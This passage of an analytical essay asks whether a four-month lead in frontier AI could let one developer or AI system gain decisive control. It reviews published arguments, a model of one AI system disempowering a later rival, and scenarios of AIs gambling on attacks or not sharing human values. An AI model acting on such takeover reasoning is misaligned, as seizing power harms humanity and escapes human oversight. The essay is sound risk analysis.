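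Christiano was answering another member of the group, who had argued that a leader doesn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could concentrate on a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's. But he agreed that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% of them if AI research became far more valuable than everything else.

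Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be decisive. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he describes a US-led coalition that barely matched Iraq's army in numbers but destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

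He expects a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be just as decisive. That conversion assumes AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At today's pace, the Gulf War is not evidence that a lead of one year, let alone four months, would win a war.

### Thirty years of lead at an industrial pace

Kokotajlo makes the same kind of conversion more explicitly. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. No country ever had a 30-year lead over all the others, so the great powers kept one another in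 check.

He then considers Christiano's prediction, as he credits it, that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead was enough at the industrial pace, 3 years should be enough at 10 times that pace, and 0.3 years at 100 times. This follows from the identity G = r × T with the capability gap G held fixed.

Kokotajlo thought that an AI project could build a lead of that length, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first atomic bomb. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI system would gain the ability to take over the world, even if progress was continuous and many projects took part.

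By Kokotajlo's rule, a four-month lead would be worth 3.3 years of progress at the industrial pace if progress ran 10 times as fast, and 33 years if it ran 100 times as fast. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress ran at least 90 times as fast. In his illustration, Kokotajlo equates six months with 15 to 150 years, but half a year at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace is only 5 to 50 years.

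Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do it, because a company needs chips, energy and other people's private inventions, and has to sell something to pay for them. If it keeps its best technology to itself, it earns less than rivals that sell theirs and so falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax an economy that AI was making rich and spend the money on a secret project. That may be right, but it is an argument about states rather than companies, and the two men already agreed about states.

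Another critic pointed out that the figure of 30 years comes from the largest countries, which were already a sizeable part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to conquest, since Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of the income of the region around Mexico but ruled it three years later.

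Members of KatjaGrace's reading group had already debated that example, and some noted that the Spaniards took leaders hostage, spread diseases they were immune to, and recruited many local rebels. Kokotajlo later added in the discussion that an AI could find local allies too. If so, the size of the technological gap is even less informative, because the outcome also depends on how divided the weaker side is.

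Historical military advantages also depended on their surroundings. One critic argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the oil, steel and trade networks it needed did not exist yet. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, then granted that the critic might be right. The critic also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, which ended in political defeat even though the most serious weapons there were left over from a war that had ended in 1989. An AI leader could have a supply problem like Germany's, since its software might be decades ahead, in industrial terms, while its chips and factories were no better than anyone else's.

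Kokotajlo eventually withdrew a different part of his argument. He had treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing, but if most ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks when general progress speeds up. A reader then asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo said it might. He had tied dominance to clock time and assumed that the time required would fall as progress accelerated, but he thought tying it directly to ideas would probably be better. He had no evidence that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year, which would have supported this approach.

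If its follower speeds up tenfold, the leader with 30 private ideas has its time lead cut from three years to under four months. Whether this helps keep power spread among many developers depends on how quickly the leader can use its ideas. If 30 extra ideas were enough to dominate the follower before, they still are. But if the leader needs a year to exploit them, the follower will now catch up before it can. For overpowering a rival on a given day, the lead in ideas seems the better measure, though 30 extra ideas probably count for less once both sides have thousands.

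### Acting before rivals catch up

Bostrom compares the leader's lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and none is far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff that lasts months or a few years could go either way.

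A follower four months behind would not yet have started when the leader finished a three-month takeoff. In a ten-year takeoff, the same follower would be 97% of the way through. It could still be weak even then, because if progress speeds up during the takeoff, most of the gain in capability comes near the end. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that if the transition takes about a year, open-source models would lag too far behind to act as a check on the leading systems. A four-month lag would be about a third of that transition.

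Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, compare the lead directly with the time needed to use it. In their model, two AI systems come into existence one after the other. The first prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the second, and the second prepares a defence. The first system ends up as the only power if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The two philosophers treat the three times as uncertain and give each a bell-shaped distribution. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the first system wins almost certainly. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its chance is about 0.3%. (The model works in any unit of time.)

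The formula does not depend on the length of the takeoff, which seems to contradict Bostrom. The model assumes that both takeoffs take equally long, so the second system finishes exactly one lag after the first, whether the takeoffs last weeks or years. It also assumes that neither system can defend itself before its own takeoff ends. If a partly developed system can defend itself, a long takeoff helps the follower, as Bostrom's comparison implies.

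Suppose that at today's pace an attack takes 12 months to prepare and a defence takes 2, with a lag of 4. The attack comes too late, because 12 is more than 4 + 2. The result after a tenfold acceleration depends on what else speeds up:

| What speeds up tenfold | Attack time | Lag + defence time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 6 months | Both survive |
| Attack and defence | 1.2 months | 4.2 months | Leader prevails |
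| Attack, defence and the follower's catching up | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | Both survive |
| Defence and half of the attack work | 6.6 months | 4.2 months | Both survive |

The follower is still four months behind in the second row, so anyone who monitored only the time gap would see no reason for concern. In the last row, half of the attack depends on building factories or persuading people, which AI doesn't speed up, and that is enough to protect the follower.

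Control is harder to achieve when there are more rivals, because the leader has to satisfy the inequality for each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also find that a system unsure whether it is first has reason to defend itself instead of attacking. If a failed attack leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, it will attack even with a small chance of success.

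The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows that a long lead doesn't necessarily bring control. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed just over four years later, in August 1949. One member of KatjaGrace's group thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted it, thinking the attack would have taken too long, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third suggested that an attack might have worked, but that the United States held back because it didn't want to risk its own destruction, and that an AI without such caution might accept the gamble.

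A short lead can also make the leader more dangerous. Alexander notes that a country with nuclear weapons whose rival will have them next year must use its advantage or lose it. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union in 1947 for this reason. If superintelligence gives the same kind of advantage, the first country to get it has a strong incentive to act at once, and a country on course to be second has a strong incentive to prevent that. A small time gap may therefore keep power spread among rivals, but it doesn't guarantee peace.

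### Preparing before an ability spreads

The time defenders have to prepare is a forward-looking time gap, so a short gap is bad for them even though it helps keep power spread among many developers. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks, so other developers are close behind and people who protect computer networks have little time to secure their systems.

How much time defenders need depends on the work. If a company needs three months to repair its systems, a four-month delay before attackers gain the ability is enough, and eight months would add little. If it needs a year, both are too short. Once the delay ends, the size of the capability gap hardly matters, because the leader's further progress does not take the older ability away from attackers, although its newer models may help defenders.

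If the pace of AI progress rises while followers stay four months behind, defenders still have four months to repair flaws, but the leader's capabilities grow more in that time. The next model may find kinds of flaws that the last one couldn't. AI tools may also speed up repairs, though some, such as replacing old equipment in a hospital, take about as long as before.

### Spending a lead on safety

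A leader can use its lead to slow down rather than to attack. Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He says the leader could use up part of its lead by moving computing power to safety research or by stopping at a critical moment, for perhaps six months. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could do this, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would race ahead.

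The relevant unit is the number of calendar months the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present level. If the rival needs four months and the leader pauses development for six, the rival would pass the leader two months before the leader resumed. An American company's nearest rival is often another American company, so its lead may be much shorter than the published gap between open-weight and closed models.

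Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to slow down together, which would gain time without any of them losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the extra time would be useful now in a way it wouldn't have been in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI reliably follow human intentions.

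His year or two is a delay for the whole field, not a gap between two developers, but the two are linked if some rivals refuse to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports and measures against distillation and theft. If China doesn't take part, the slowdown can last only as long as the American lead. CAISI's estimate of that lead, eight months, is one of the longest and is still less than a year. Export controls could lengthen the lead, but predicting that requires a forecast of China's future pace, which a gap measured from past progress doesn't provide.

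Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short, because making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He considers the American lead "nowhere near that long", so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. If negotiations fail, he would have American developers proceed as slowly as they can without losing to China, using up almost all of their lead.

Smaller measures cause shorter delays. Anthropic has committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that following this rule throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If these estimates are right, a company with a four-month lead could keep most of it even if its competitors didn't follow the rule.

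AI labour could make each month of a lead more productive. Suppose that a safety programme takes 12 months with human researchers, and that AI can do nine of those months' work ten times as fast. The other three months might be spent on training runs or on public debate, which Amodei also wants to allow time for. The programme would then take 3.9 months, just short enough to fit into a four-month lead. If AI could speed up only six months of the work, the programme would take 6.6 months and would not fit. Lifland doubts that a year or two will be enough, even with AI companies' plans to use AI for safety research.

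Acceleration also means the leader gives up more progress with each month of delay. If AI researchers are developing more capable systems as quickly as they are making existing ones safe, the extra labour may add no safety margin. The extra labour helps most if the leader stops improving its model and puts the AI researchers to work on safety.

A longer lead, even one sought for safety, means a greater concentration of power. Aschenbrenner hopes democratic countries will have a lead of about two years, but he also writes that a couple of years would mean complete dominance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several powers. They imagine that each advanced AI system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. Humanity then has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler if one system wins, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side and may be able to protect it as part of a coalition.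 They admit that humans could also become casualties of a long war among the systems.

### When a fixed level is enough

For some purposes, a country or company needs only a certain level of capability, and further progress by its rival changes little. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example. A country that can still retaliate after an attack doesn't need as many warheads as its enemy. Aschenbrenner observes that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could overwhelm the other by quickly building more. If both had gone down to zero, either could have gained a huge advantage by secretly building a few.

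In cases like these, the important dates are when each side reaches the sufficient level. Suppose the level is 15 ECI points above the leader and 20 above the follower, and both gain 15 points a year. The leader reaches it in 12 months and the follower in 16, so the follower is vulnerable for four months. Once both have reached it, neither the capability gap nor the time gap matters for this purpose, however large it becomes.

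Defence against hacking may work the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a large system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. If both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can fix them, and the attack fails. A developer that can find and fix nearly all the flaws in its systems could be safe from a more capable rival, at least until that rival discovers a new kind of flaw.

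The level of force sufficient for deterrence may rise as the leader improves. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent by locating submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and producing thousands of interceptors for each missile. If he is right, a force that deters the leader now won't deter it once it has superintelligence, and the follower's safety will again depend on the capability gap. His claim concerns technology that doesn't exist yet, whereas finding submarines in deep water is known to be physically difficult. This is a reason to doubt that deterrence would fail within a few months of the leader's breakthrough, but not to assume it would last for decades.

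### A four-month gap in each argument

The effects in this table assume that the follower stays the same number of months behind.

| Argument | Quantity it needs | Effect of acceleration | Effect of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader can overpower its rivals on a given day | Capability gap on that day, in real effects | Gap grows and the argument weakens | Gap shrinks and the argument strengthens |
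| Rivals will catch up before the leader can take control | Forward-looking time gap, compared with attack and defence times | Attacks take less time, so more of them fit into the lead | Attacks take longer, so fewer of them fit |
| Defenders can prepare before an ability spreads | Forward-looking time gap, compared with the time repairs take | Same number of months, but a larger jump to prepare for | Same number of months and a smaller jump |
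| A leader can afford to delay for safety | Calendar months until the nearest rival reaches its level | Same number of months, but each month of delay gives up more progress | Same number of months, and each month of delay gives up less |
| The weaker side can deter the stronger | Dates when each side reaches a sufficient level | Both dates come sooner, unless the level rises too | Both dates come later |

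If the follower instead stays the same number of points behind, acceleration doesn't change the first row but shortens the time gaps in the others. Shorter gaps help keep power spread among developers, but leave less time for repairs and safety research.

A four-month gap supports multipolarity if progress continues at about today's pace and taking control requires slow work, such as building an army or winning over allies. The leader's advantage is then about 5 ECI points, and its rivals will reach its present level before it can do much with that advantage. The case is stronger if several rivals are equally close behind, since the leader would have to defeat all of them.

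The same four months count against multipolarity if the pace rises sharply while the lag stays the same. A tenfold rise turns the 5-point gap into 50 points, and a follower four months behind has no time to respond to an attack that AI can plan and carry out in six weeks. Some forecasts of AI that automates its own research combine both conditions. In those forecasts, a short time gap today is weak evidence that power will stay spread out, because that would require the gap to shrink about as fast as progress accelerates.

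The figure doesn't help answer other questions. If every major power already has a deterrent that the leader can't defeat, the leader can't conquer any of them, whether the gap is four months or forty. The published gap also compares the best closed model with the best open-weight one, so it doesn't measure how close the closed developers are to one another. Three companies with equally good closed models could balance each other even if open-weight models fell years behind. An open-weight model four months behind the frontier gives little power to a group that can download it but can't afford the dozens of specialised chips needed to run it.
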